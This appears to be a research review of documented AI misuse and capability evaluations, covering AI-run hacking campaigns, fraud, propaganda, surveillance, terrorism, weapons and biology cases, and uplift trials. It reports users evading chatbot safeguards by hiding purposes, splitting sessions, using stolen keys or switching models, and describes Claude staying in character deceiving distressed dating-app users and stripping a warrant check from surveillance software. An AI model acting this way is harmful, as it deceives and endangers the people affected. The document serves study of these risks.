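| Case | Attacker's prior skill | AI's part | Targets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (September 2025) | High | 80–90% of tactical work | About 30 organisations | A handful of break-ins |
| GTG-20006, Russia-linked (reported September 2026) | Probably high | Some work at every stage; people chose each target | More than 20 organisations | Email from at least eight organisations, drone software, identity records |
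| GTG-10007, including two undergraduates (reported September 2026) | Trained, some industry experience | Constant search for flaws; much of the intrusion work | About 50 organisations | Data from a company and a government agency; access to a retailer |
| ShinyHunters affiliates (reported September 2026) | Probably experienced | Nearly all the work in one attack | About 200 customers through one provider | Data theft and extortion |
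| Lone hacktivist (spring 2026) | Unclear | Coding, scouting and help with break-ins | 42 organisations | Access to at least 14 |
| JadePuffer (June 2026) | Probably low | Nearly everything after the setup | One known victim | 1,342 items encrypted beyond recovery |
| Thai finance ministry (June–July 2026) | Unclear | Much of the exploration inside the network | One ministry | Several systems compromised, no sign of data theft |
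| Binance (June–October 2026) | Probably high | One known step, using Binance's own tool | One exchange | $6.3 billion stolen, about $2.85 billion frozen |

The share of a hack that AI carries out is a poor predictor of the damage. JadePuffer's agent did almost all the work and hit one known victim, while the Binance hackers stole billions after months of old-fashioned deception. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its own cases, where people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

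### Novices made capable, or skilled attackers made faster?

AI has both sped up skilled attackers and helped unskilled people carry out attacks, but the evidence that it speeds up skilled attackers is much better. GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 almost certainly had the expertise already. So did GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal in the same Anthropic report who had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial companies. With AI, this attacker found a method that worked against one AI company and then tried it on about thirty others in four days. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

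There are fewer clear novices, and they have mostly done less damage. OECD's *Thai Fugitive Uses AI Chatbots to Learn Hacking, Commits Cybercrimes* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a 26-year-old who taught himself hacking with chatbots. He broke into police databases to try to erase his arrest warrants and later hacked a gaming website. The losses came to just over 200,000 baht (several thousand US dollars), and the police caught him. The amateur who broke into 14 companies in Kashif's report is a more worrying example, and JadePuffer's operator may be another.

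These cases refute the claim that AI is useful only to experts. They can't show how common such novices are or how much AI added to what they could do. Anthropic thinks the campaigns in its September report would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is plausible as far as the amount of work goes, since one person without AI can't search dozens of networks at once. But nobody watched the same people attempt the same attacks without AI. The fugitive might have learned from videos, and the hacktivist might have attacked five organisations instead of 42.

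The two effects may also overlap. The undergraduates had some training and presumably became both faster and more capable. The ShinyHunters affiliates knew how to steal data but not how each victim's systems worked. Most people who gain from AI might be in this middle group, which people tend to overlook when they debate about "novices" and "experts".

### Have state hackers lost their advantage?

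CyberScoop summarised Anthropic's September report as saying that AI "has removed the skill advantage" of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals. Anthropic's own wording is nearly as strong. The report says that the two now differ mainly in their goals, and that investigators can no longer assume a government is behind a sophisticated attack.

The second point is convincing. If a hacktivist and an intelligence service both use AI agents to write tools and search networks, their work may look alike. But attackers can leave similar traces without being equally skilled. The lone hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, while GTG-1002 got into only a handful of about 30. This doesn't show that the hacktivist was more skilled than the Chinese state, because political parties' websites are generally much easier to break into than major technology companies.

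*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, July 2026) seems to support the opposite view. It reviews reports of misuse from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and concludes that attackers use language models to speed up their work but "rarely for novel attacks". If state hackers are special because they invent new attacks, then AI had not given everyone else that ability.

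However, Happe and colleagues also think that the skill needed for hacking has dropped sharply. The two views are compatible because, as the previous section explained, many organisations leave known flaws unrepaired for a long time. A newcomer who can carry out old attacks competently is dangerous to them without inventing new ones. JadePuffer relied partly on a weakness that had been public since 2021.

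Their finding may also be out of date. At least some of the reports they reviewed date from 2025, and Anthropic's later cases include the hacktivist's WordPress flaw and the undergraduates' search for unknown flaws. Yet Anthropic still says that none of its cases depended on an entirely novel technique. This is possible because an attacker can exploit a newly discovered flaw with a known technique. By mid-2026 attackers were using AI to find new flaws, but there was little sign of new kinds of attack.

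Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, interpreted the Binance theft differently in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He thinks the new element was the hackers' use of one of Binance's own AI tools against it. He said the tampered software, the fake recruiter and the reuse of stolen passwords were all familiar methods that didn't require an AI model.

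Segal's claim is about what the hackers needed, which may differ from what they used. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. They might have used it to prepare the fake interview without leaving a trace that Binance could find. Even so, the theft is some evidence against the view that AI has made lone criminals equal to states. The hackers spent about four months on one target and invented a company and its chief executive. AI can write the job advertisement, but a lone criminal still needs patience and other people to play the parts.

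The theft also suggests a danger that the idea of artificial expertise doesn't cover well. A company's internal AI tool may have access to systems and data that an outsider lacks. If so, an attacker who hijacks it mainly gains that access, rather than expertise.

State hackers probably still have an advantage, though it is smaller and depends less on technical skill. They have money, time and knowledge of particular targets. Ersin Uzun of the Rochester Institute of Technology said in Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* that attacks on industrial control systems require deep knowledge of the specific site, which AI tools may not have on their own.

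### How far can we trust these reports?

Much of what is publicly known about AI-assisted hacking comes from the companies that make the AI. They have evidence nobody else has, because they can read what attackers asked for. But Anthropic, for example, can see only what people do with Claude. It assumes that attackers use other companies' models in similar ways, which is reasonable but hard to check.

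Researchers have often found attacks run with open-source agents only by luck. Hunt.io learned about the Thai operation because the attackers left their server open. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was able to examine another campaign because the attacker's agent accidentally exposed its files. That agent ran mainly on DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

A developer can also overlook misuse on its own platform. The hacktivist worked for a month with access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from legitimate users. Anthropic found this case, but stolen keys presumably make other such cases harder to notice.

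Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel ones. This is a sensible way to warn other defenders, but it means the cases can't be used to estimate the average outcome. They don't show, for example, how many people asked Claude for malware, got something that didn't work and gave up.

Money could affect the reports too. Anthropic sells Claude to defenders, and it argued in its report on GTG-1002 that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. A story about how much hackers achieved with Claude is therefore partly an advertisement. It also reveals that the company's safeguards failed for a while, which gives Anthropic a reason to play the story down. It isn't obvious which incentive is stronger. Security companies' interests are simpler. Sysdig sells products that detect attacks like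 JadePuffer's, and Segal's firm sells a system for spotting suspicious activity on video calls, like the one the Binance hackers used for their fake interview.

The cases could still be real, and some have outside support. Microsoft described the Russia-linked group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi in July 2026, two months before Anthropic published its account. Binance had to explain a loss that was publicly visible. GTG-1002 is harder to check because Anthropic named no victims and released no technical traces that other investigators could look for in their own systems. Several companies now support the basic claim that AI agents have carried out most of the steps in real attacks, but the 80–90% figure still depends on the GTG-1002 report.

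The cases may also understate what attackers will soon be able to do. The hackers in Anthropic's September report used its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no hacking with Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. Safeguards may be the reason, since Anthropic says they greatly reduce these two models' ability to perform harmful tasks, but a company can report only the misuse it detects.

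## What do recorded cases of fraud, propaganda, terrorism and weapons work show?

### Fraud

Outside hacking, the best figures on AI misuse are for fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts about a million complaints that the public sent to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. Of these, 22,364 were "AI related", with reported losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion reported across all complaints.

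A local television report, KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), treats all of these as AI-enabled scams, but the FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information in it refers to AI at all. The count may include people who only suspected that a scammer used a chatbot, or who put money into a sham company that claimed to trade with AI. It also misses victims who never noticed the AI, and the FBI thinks there are many of them in investment scams. The first error makes the count too high and the second makes it too low, and nobody knows which is bigger. The FBI didn't use the label in earlier years, so the figures can't show whether AI-related fraud is growing.

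The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, almost twice the $20,700 average for all complaints. This is partly because investment fraud, which costs victims far more than most scams, makes up a larger share of the AI-related complaints. The table compares average losses within four kinds of fraud, calculated from the FBI's totals.

| Kind of fraud | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of this kind | Average AI-related loss | Average loss, all complaints |
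|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | 7.3% | $145,000 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | 1.0% | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Technical support | $19 million | 0.9% | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance and confidence | $19 million | 2.0% | $30,000 | $40,000 |

Average AI-related losses are larger for two kinds of fraud and smaller for the other two. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. The AI-related average for this fraud comes from only 135 complaints, so a few very large losses could explain it. These figures give little reason to think that AI makes each victim lose much more. AI might do more harm by letting scammers reach more people, which average losses don't measure.

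Interpol, the international police organisation, estimates that AI-enabled financial fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than fraud without AI, according to the Irish Examiner's *Interpol*. This needn't conflict with the FBI's averages, because a gang that pays fewer workers or finds more victims makes more profit even if each victim loses the same amount. But if the richest gangs were the first to adopt AI, AI would explain only part of the difference.

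In most scams, AI supplies labour and fluent language more than specialist knowledge. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 43 online safety experts, covering scams, child safety, elections, harassment and violent extremism. The experts said a romance scammer who used to message a few people can now oversee chatbots that message many more. One said scammers no longer "need that much skill", and another expected people who had never committed fraud to try it because it had become so easy.

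These are informed opinions rather than counts, and the second is a forecast. The workshops took place between March 2024 and January 2025, before the current models came out. The clearest example the experts gave of AI removing a skill barrier was faked sexual images. Making one used to take time and expertise with Photoshop, but a teenager can now do it with an app.

Europol's *The evolving threat landscape. How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime* (2026) likewise warns that AI lowers the barrier to entry and calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime. AI is probably not the only reason for the growth, since Europol also describes a market where fraudsters can pay other criminals to do the technical work.

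Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a large-scale case of automated deception. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which users had to pay to keep chatting. It advertised the apps as fully human, but Claude operated about three-quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 characters, who talked to at least 25,000 people and sent roughly 2.36 million messages. If a paid writer sent 500 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 340 writers to send that many.

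The studio still hired real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, because Claude couldn't do either task and both made the apps seem genuine. Claude's safeguards did almost nothing to stop the deception, because each conversation looked like ordinary role play. Even when Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, as it did in a few chats with people who were seriously ill or in distress, it stayed in character. Anthropic reports how many people the apps reached but not how much money those people lost.

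AI may be less useful to gangs that already have cheap labour than to newcomers who would otherwise have to pay staff. Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes most of them to organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to do the work.

### Propaganda

AI can write propaganda cheaply, but getting people to read it is much harder. In Kenya, one person used Claude to turn talking points into batches of exactly 50 tweets that praised a minister and claimed the opposition was falling apart. Anthropic found that the tweets failed to reach real people. The same person also used this method to advertise shops.

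Anthropic rated this campaign as Category One on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far a campaign has spread beyond the accounts its operators control. A Malaysian campaign reached Category Two, meaning it used several platforms but didn't spread to real communities. Three other campaigns, linked to Iranian state institutions, officials in the United Arab Emirates and a supporter of a Bangladeshi party, reached Category Three. Anthropic would have needed evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy to rate them higher.

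The Bangladeshi case most closely fits the artificial expertise argument's picture of a lone amateur. One person used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories aimed at rural voters with limited literacy. The operator also automated video uploads to YouTube. Matching videos appeared on several channels across three platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience.

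The Malaysian campaign shows why operators' own figures are unreliable. It used about a thousand fake accounts and profiled voters in all 222 constituencies. It ran on a commercial platform that Anthropic links to a technology company in Istanbul. The platform's dashboard recorded millions of views for one senior official. But the platform also had a setting for how many artificial views each target should get, and someone requested a million for the prime minister, so a politician who bought this service might have paid mainly for fake popularity.

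The people in the Russian cases didn't need to find an audience because they already worked for or supplied state media. They included a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova and an employee who prepared captions and scripts for live television. Claude did the work of translators and sub-editors, and at least some of its text went on air. Still, one Telegram post that Anthropic traced had only about 2,000 views. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the outlets' output came from Claude.

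Some campaigns don't need a large audience. People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude study about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts and then hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know that AI was involved. In the Emirati campaign, the operator wrote testimony for two people to give to the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses. Anthropic couldn't confirm whether they gave it. If they did, convincing a few diplomats could matter more than posting thousands of tweets.

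These numbers don't measure whether anyone changed their mind or their vote. But the Kenyan tweets reached few people, which is fairly good evidence that they had little effect.

### Surveillance

Surveillance suits AI better because a government doesn't have to persuade the people it watches. In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to build a system for the state intelligence service that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards across all three national mobile networks. Anthropic describes Claude as the project's main engineering workforce. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes reports on individual phone numbers.

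Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban didn't shut down the system, which runs on the intelligence service's own computers with a locally installed AI model. Human Rights Watch has documented the Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists. The number of people the intelligence service has found with this system is unknown.

AI also replaced language skills and office staff. An operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to write to people in Syria in the local dialect and try to recruit them to inform on Uyghur fighters. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. It also reports that a Chinese unit watching religious groups once needed many teams of analysts, but now a single office produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant.

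Claude refused some of these requests, including several for covert interrogation. It refused less reliably when people asked for software rather than a report on a named person. Two Iranian units got Claude to help build surveillance tools, including a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times app and collected users' identities. One of the units claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, though it may have profiled many of them without Claude's help.

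### Terrorism

The most detailed evidence on terrorists' use of AI concerns Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeast Nigeria. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews with former members in summer 2025 and early 2026. For the underlying study, Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed 27 people, most of them more than once, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

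The former members said that both of the group's main factions used chatbots to identify captured weapons, improve explosives, plan attacks and review what had gone wrong. Foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, brought laptops and taught selected commanders how to get around the chatbots' refusals. Each faction had a special unit that managed the accounts. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so they passed their questions to a commander or the AI unit.

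This is good evidence that Boko Haram used AI, because former members of the two factions gave similar accounts even though the factions are rivals and received training through different contacts. It is weaker evidence that AI made the group more dangerous. Former members said that their bombs became more powerful and their attacks better coordinated, but the study doesn't measure the improvement or claim that AI made any attack possible.

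One former fighter recalled that Boko Haram once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and that it later learned from AI to send as few as 20. The advice may have helped, but the commanders might have learned the same lesson from losing 60 men. The claim about explosives is more worrying, because practice is an especially dangerous way to learn bomb-making. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes another former fighter as saying, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." If that is right, AI can replace some of the practical experience that bomb-makers would otherwise need. But a chatbot's mistakes can also kill bomb-makers, and anyone who died that way could not be interviewed.

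Evidence from Europe and North America is thinner. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (October 2026) counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. In the most recent, police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack, possibly using AI. The count doesn't measure how much AI helped the plotters, and without the total number of plots over the same period, it gives little indication of how common AI-involved plots are.

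The ICCT overstates the Boko Haram study's findings when it concludes that terrorists can easily bypass all of the chatbots' protections. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as writing that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards", and the study didn't test the latest ones. Getting around some safeguards may still be enough for a group that can switch between six companies' chatbots.

Tests also suggest that the protections are weak. In a Tech Against Terrorism test cited by the ICCT, a third of 27 models gave answers that the testers judged useful to terrorists. Juelich reports that in November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce attack plans that its investigators judged viable. In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, these tests establish plausibility. They don't show that a terrorist could carry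 out the plans, which may also require finding accomplices and avoiding arrest.

Subrahmanian's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) predicts that AI will probably lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning, while also giving counterterrorism agencies better tools, but "will not transform terrorism overnight".

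Juelich and Subrahmanian disagree less than they seem to, because Juelich argues that terrorists have adopted AI faster than experts realised, while Subrahmanian forecasts its effect. A group can adopt a tool quickly and get only modest benefits from it. But Boko Haram was already using AI for much more than propaganda, so "gradual" doesn't mean that little has happened yet.

### Conventional weapons

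The people in Anthropic's six conventional-weapons cases were not beginners. Three cases were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In the four that involved designing weapons, the users already had access to the hardware and expertise with it, and mainly needed software or documents.

The group in northern Yemen got furthest. It was working on a guided rocket and longer-range missiles, and used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers, with one writing code and another checking it. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, because the group hid its purpose and split the work between sessions. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a usable weapon.

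A small team of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones they designed to choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human's approval. They tested the software in simulation and on real circuit boards. One user in China drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. Another built software for planning attacks on air defences and at one point set its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic linked that user to Chinese military research institutions.

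The remaining two cases are weapons work only in a broad sense. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to find intermediaries for goods that European export controls kept out of Russia, and a Chinese defence writer compiled public information about foreign energy weapons. AI did the work of clerks and researchers. A request for a price quote looks harmless by itself, so safeguards that examine one message at a time are unlikely to catch this kind of misuse.

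### Biological research

All the users in Anthropic's five biological cases were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. It included the cases because the research was dual-use, meaning that it could help people make either medicines or weapons. The safeguards had mixed results.

| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the chikungunya virus | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
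| Bird flu in mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing | Kept the work on weak models |
| Viruses related to smallpox | Drafted a grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Animal venoms | Helped build a database and a tool for designing molecules | Mostly did not intervene |
| Redesigned toxins | Helped with research and progress reports | Mostly did not intervene |

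The chikungunya case caused concern partly because a military institute was due to do the research, which aimed to find changes that could make the virus spread better or evade immunity. The scientists reached Claude through a service that hid their location. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the service's operator returned within days and began sending other companies' models the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic couldn't stop the research, although it did stop Claude from helping with the most sensitive requests.

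The bird flu case is more encouraging. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but safeguards kept the researcher from using stronger models than Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 for the work. Anthropic judges that these two models gave limited, mostly clerical help.

The safeguards allowed the work in the venom and toxin cases, as designed. Anthropic built them mainly to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these users were experts studying new molecules with medical uses. The toxin researcher asked Claude to describe some agents vaguely in official progress reports. This looks suspicious, although scientists on a national programme may have ordinary reasons for secrecy.

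These cases are not evidence for Amodei's fear that AI will give a disturbed loner the skills of a virologist, because the people involved already had the skills. The cases fit better with the worry that AI will speed up state programmes, but the evidence for that is slight. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It says the five cases don't show that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

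### Where has cheap expertise increased harm?

As with hacking, nobody has compared the same people with and without AI, so it is hard to say exactly how much harm AI has added. The case that it added harm is strongest for fraud and surveillance. The dating-app studio probably wouldn't have hired hundreds of writers to do what Claude did, and one consultant could hardly have built a national surveillance system so easily without AI. In both cases, the operators already had a way to reach their victims, and AI supplied most of what they lacked.

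In propaganda and weapons work, AI has increased what people produce, with much less known harm so far. A propagandist with 1,500 headlines still needs readers, as a missile engineer with new software needs a working rocket. These limits may not last, because the Russian editors already had an audience and the Yemeni group can test another rocket.

The lack of numbers matters most for terrorism. If former fighters are right that AI made their bombs more powerful, it has probably already contributed to deaths, but nobody has counted them. Nobody has counted the arrests that followed from AI-assisted surveillance either.

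Few of the people in these cases were lone novices. Most had colleagues, money or professional training, like many of the hackers in Anthropic's report. This could mean that AI mainly helps organised and skilled people, but it could also reflect which cases Anthropic noticed and chose to publish.

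## How much does AI help someone who lacks the skill?

Recorded cases are weak evidence of how much AI helps someone who lacks the skill, because they have no comparison group. Researchers instead estimate the effect by running trials with novices, testing models without a human user, or asking experts.

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure how much AI helps novices. Researchers randomly assign novices to get either AI or only the internet, then compare how many in each group succeed. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally talented and determined. But trials are slow, and because it would be unethical to ask volunteers to make a weapon, researchers have to choose harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones.

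A capability evaluation tests the model alone, and testers can repeat it for each new model. The result may overstate how much help a beginner could get from the model, or understate what the beginner and the model could do together.

Experts can estimate things that are very hard to test, such as how many more criminals would attempt an attack if it became easier. Their estimates can cover everything from the first attempt to the final damage, but they are still informed guesses.

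### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they spent four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory, trying to teach themselves five tasks. Together, the tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus. The participants got safety training and a general lesson on using AI, but nobody taught them any biology or told them which materials to use.

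Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to the AI group and could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the usual safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who was in which group.

The main measure was whether a person completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

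AI made no detectable difference to the main result, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but only nine people succeeded. As a result, the success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

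The other results point towards a modest benefit. With AI, 68.8% of people learned to grow cells, compared with 55.3% without it, and they did so about six days sooner. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks that few people finished. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

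Amodei's figure from the same period was a doubling or tripling of the likelihood of success. A doubling is within this range, but a tripling is above it. But he was describing Anthropic's own measurements, which may have covered different tasks.

The participants' chats give some clues about why AI didn't help more. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong materials for work with DNA, a mistake a beginner is unlikely to notice. Some participants also used the models poorly, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. But people who used AI more were not clearly more successful, so extra effort alone might not have helped.

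Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits the idea that tacit knowledge is easier to pick up by watching someone. During the trial, the people with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial also gives some support to the view that tacit knowledge is an overrated barrier. Growing cells requires sterile technique and visual judgment, which people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half of the group without AI learned them anyway.

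The trial's participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would, and they practised the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. So even the 5% or 6% who completed the central tasks had not shown that they could do the whole job alone.

### Novices at a computer

AI helps novices much more when the biology is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9).

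Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The comparison slightly favors the novices, because they had ample time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The sample was also small. Ten people answered all the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and the other 47 typically did one longer programming task each.

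The participants in both studies used AI models of about the same age, so differences between the models probably don't explain much of the gap between the results. The measures aren't strictly comparable, since one study counted correct answers and the other counted completed laboratory work. Still, the AI of mid-2025 seems to have given beginners much of an expert's knowledge but little of an expert's ability to do the work. In terms of the earlier three-step example, it helped people with the first step, but they still failed at later ones.

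Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than novices did when using them. A person can make an AI's work worse by asking the wrong question or rejecting a correct answer. Trials with novices may therefore underestimate the danger from someone who lets the model do everything.

### Why old results don't settle the matter

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it six months later. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and had access to GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. All of these models were old by December 2026.

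Better models could remove some of the reasons AI didn't help more. They might recommend the right materials, or ask for a photograph when the user doesn't think to send one. A user's lack of manual skill is a harder problem, though Hong and colleagues suggest that augmented reality might eventually help AI teach physical technique. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

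Newer models don't necessarily give beginners a large advantage in the laboratory. Better scores on written questions were a poor guide to laboratory success in 2025, and they might still be. Finding out would require repeating the trial with current models, preferably with many more people.

Progress in hacking suggests how quickly a null result can become outdated. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, it would have grown roughly tenfold in the 16 months between the end of the laboratory trial and December 2026. Laboratory success may not grow at the same rate, but a hacking result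 that old would be nearly useless as a guide to current models.

### Breaking into a company for $168

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder test, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

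Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The models started on a computer that could reach the network, but they had no passwords for it. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that they were given only a goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems. To reach it, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier tests.

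*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts on the test network, which AISI had spent five months building. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its attempts. The newer model took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

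The models had several advantages that a real attacker might lack:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI was watching for an attack and responding to it.
- Some of Windows' built-in protection was off for technical reasons.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

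The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these. Over 15 hours of experiments, a good security team would have many chances to notice something odd, though plenty of companies have no one watching at night. The router mistake is less reassuring than it may seem, because ordinary companies presumably make such mistakes too. AISI built the network with a specialist security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design, but the mistake got past all of them.

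Other differences could make a real company easier to attack. Zero Energy was small, with no real employees to deceive and no old, forgotten systems. It also lacked the cloud services most companies use, and those services could help either attackers or defenders.

Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measured how often the model could find unknown flaws in software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% to 17% at each level for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, which Irregular calls "Elite".

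### When the model needs no skilled operator

Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the Zero Energy result doesn't strictly measure uplift. But when a model can carry out an attack after receiving only a goal, the user's skill matters much less, and testing the model alone comes close to testing what a novice could do with it.

OpenAI's definition of "Critical" hacking ability, the level at which it thinks its models need especially strong protections, covers this situation. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at its launch in November 2026, and AISI thinks its own results support the rating for both Astra models.

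In Zero Energy, the AI supplied nearly all of what the earlier formula called effective capability. A complete beginner would almost certainly fail this test without AI, but a beginner who could run GPT-6.2 Astra in the same conditions would have succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The difference between these success rates is a more informative measure of uplift than their ratio, which makes little sense when the rate without AI is close to zero.

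The comparison has limits, because AISI's staff had a model without safeguards, connected it to suitable tools and gave it a target it could reach. A beginner would have to arrange all of this. A criminal would also need to make money from the break-in and avoid arrest. JadePuffer's operator seems to have been bad at making money, since the agent never saved the key needed to restore the victim's data.

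Getting a model without safeguards may be the hardest of these steps for now. Open-weight models could change this, because people who run a model themselves can remove its safeguards. AISI found in 2025 that the best open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models at hacking tasks, and later found a narrower gap. If the gap stays about that size, a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra could be free to download during 2027. AISI cautions that its measurement doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

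A skilled person could also get better results from the model. AISI expects that human guidance, better tools or a larger budget could improve its performance. So experts may benefit too, even if the change is less dramatic for someone who could already break into a network.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to laboratory biology. A chatbot can't handle the equipment, so its user has to, and a test of the model alone gives little evidence of whether that person will succeed.

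### Finding people and guiding drones

The argument may also apply outside hacking. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests of two other kinds of work that used to require scarce experts. Intelligence analysts find out who people are and where they are, and weapons engineers write the software that guides a weapon to its target.

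In one test, models had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person. The accounts came from two fictional protest movements. A typical case contained about 37,000 words, which a human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes.

In another test, models had to locate photographs without searching the internet. Mythos Preview's median error over 6,000 photographs was 37 kilometres, compared with about 151 kilometres for the best players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from street images. The comparison is rough because the players had different images and could move around in them, though moving around should have helped them.

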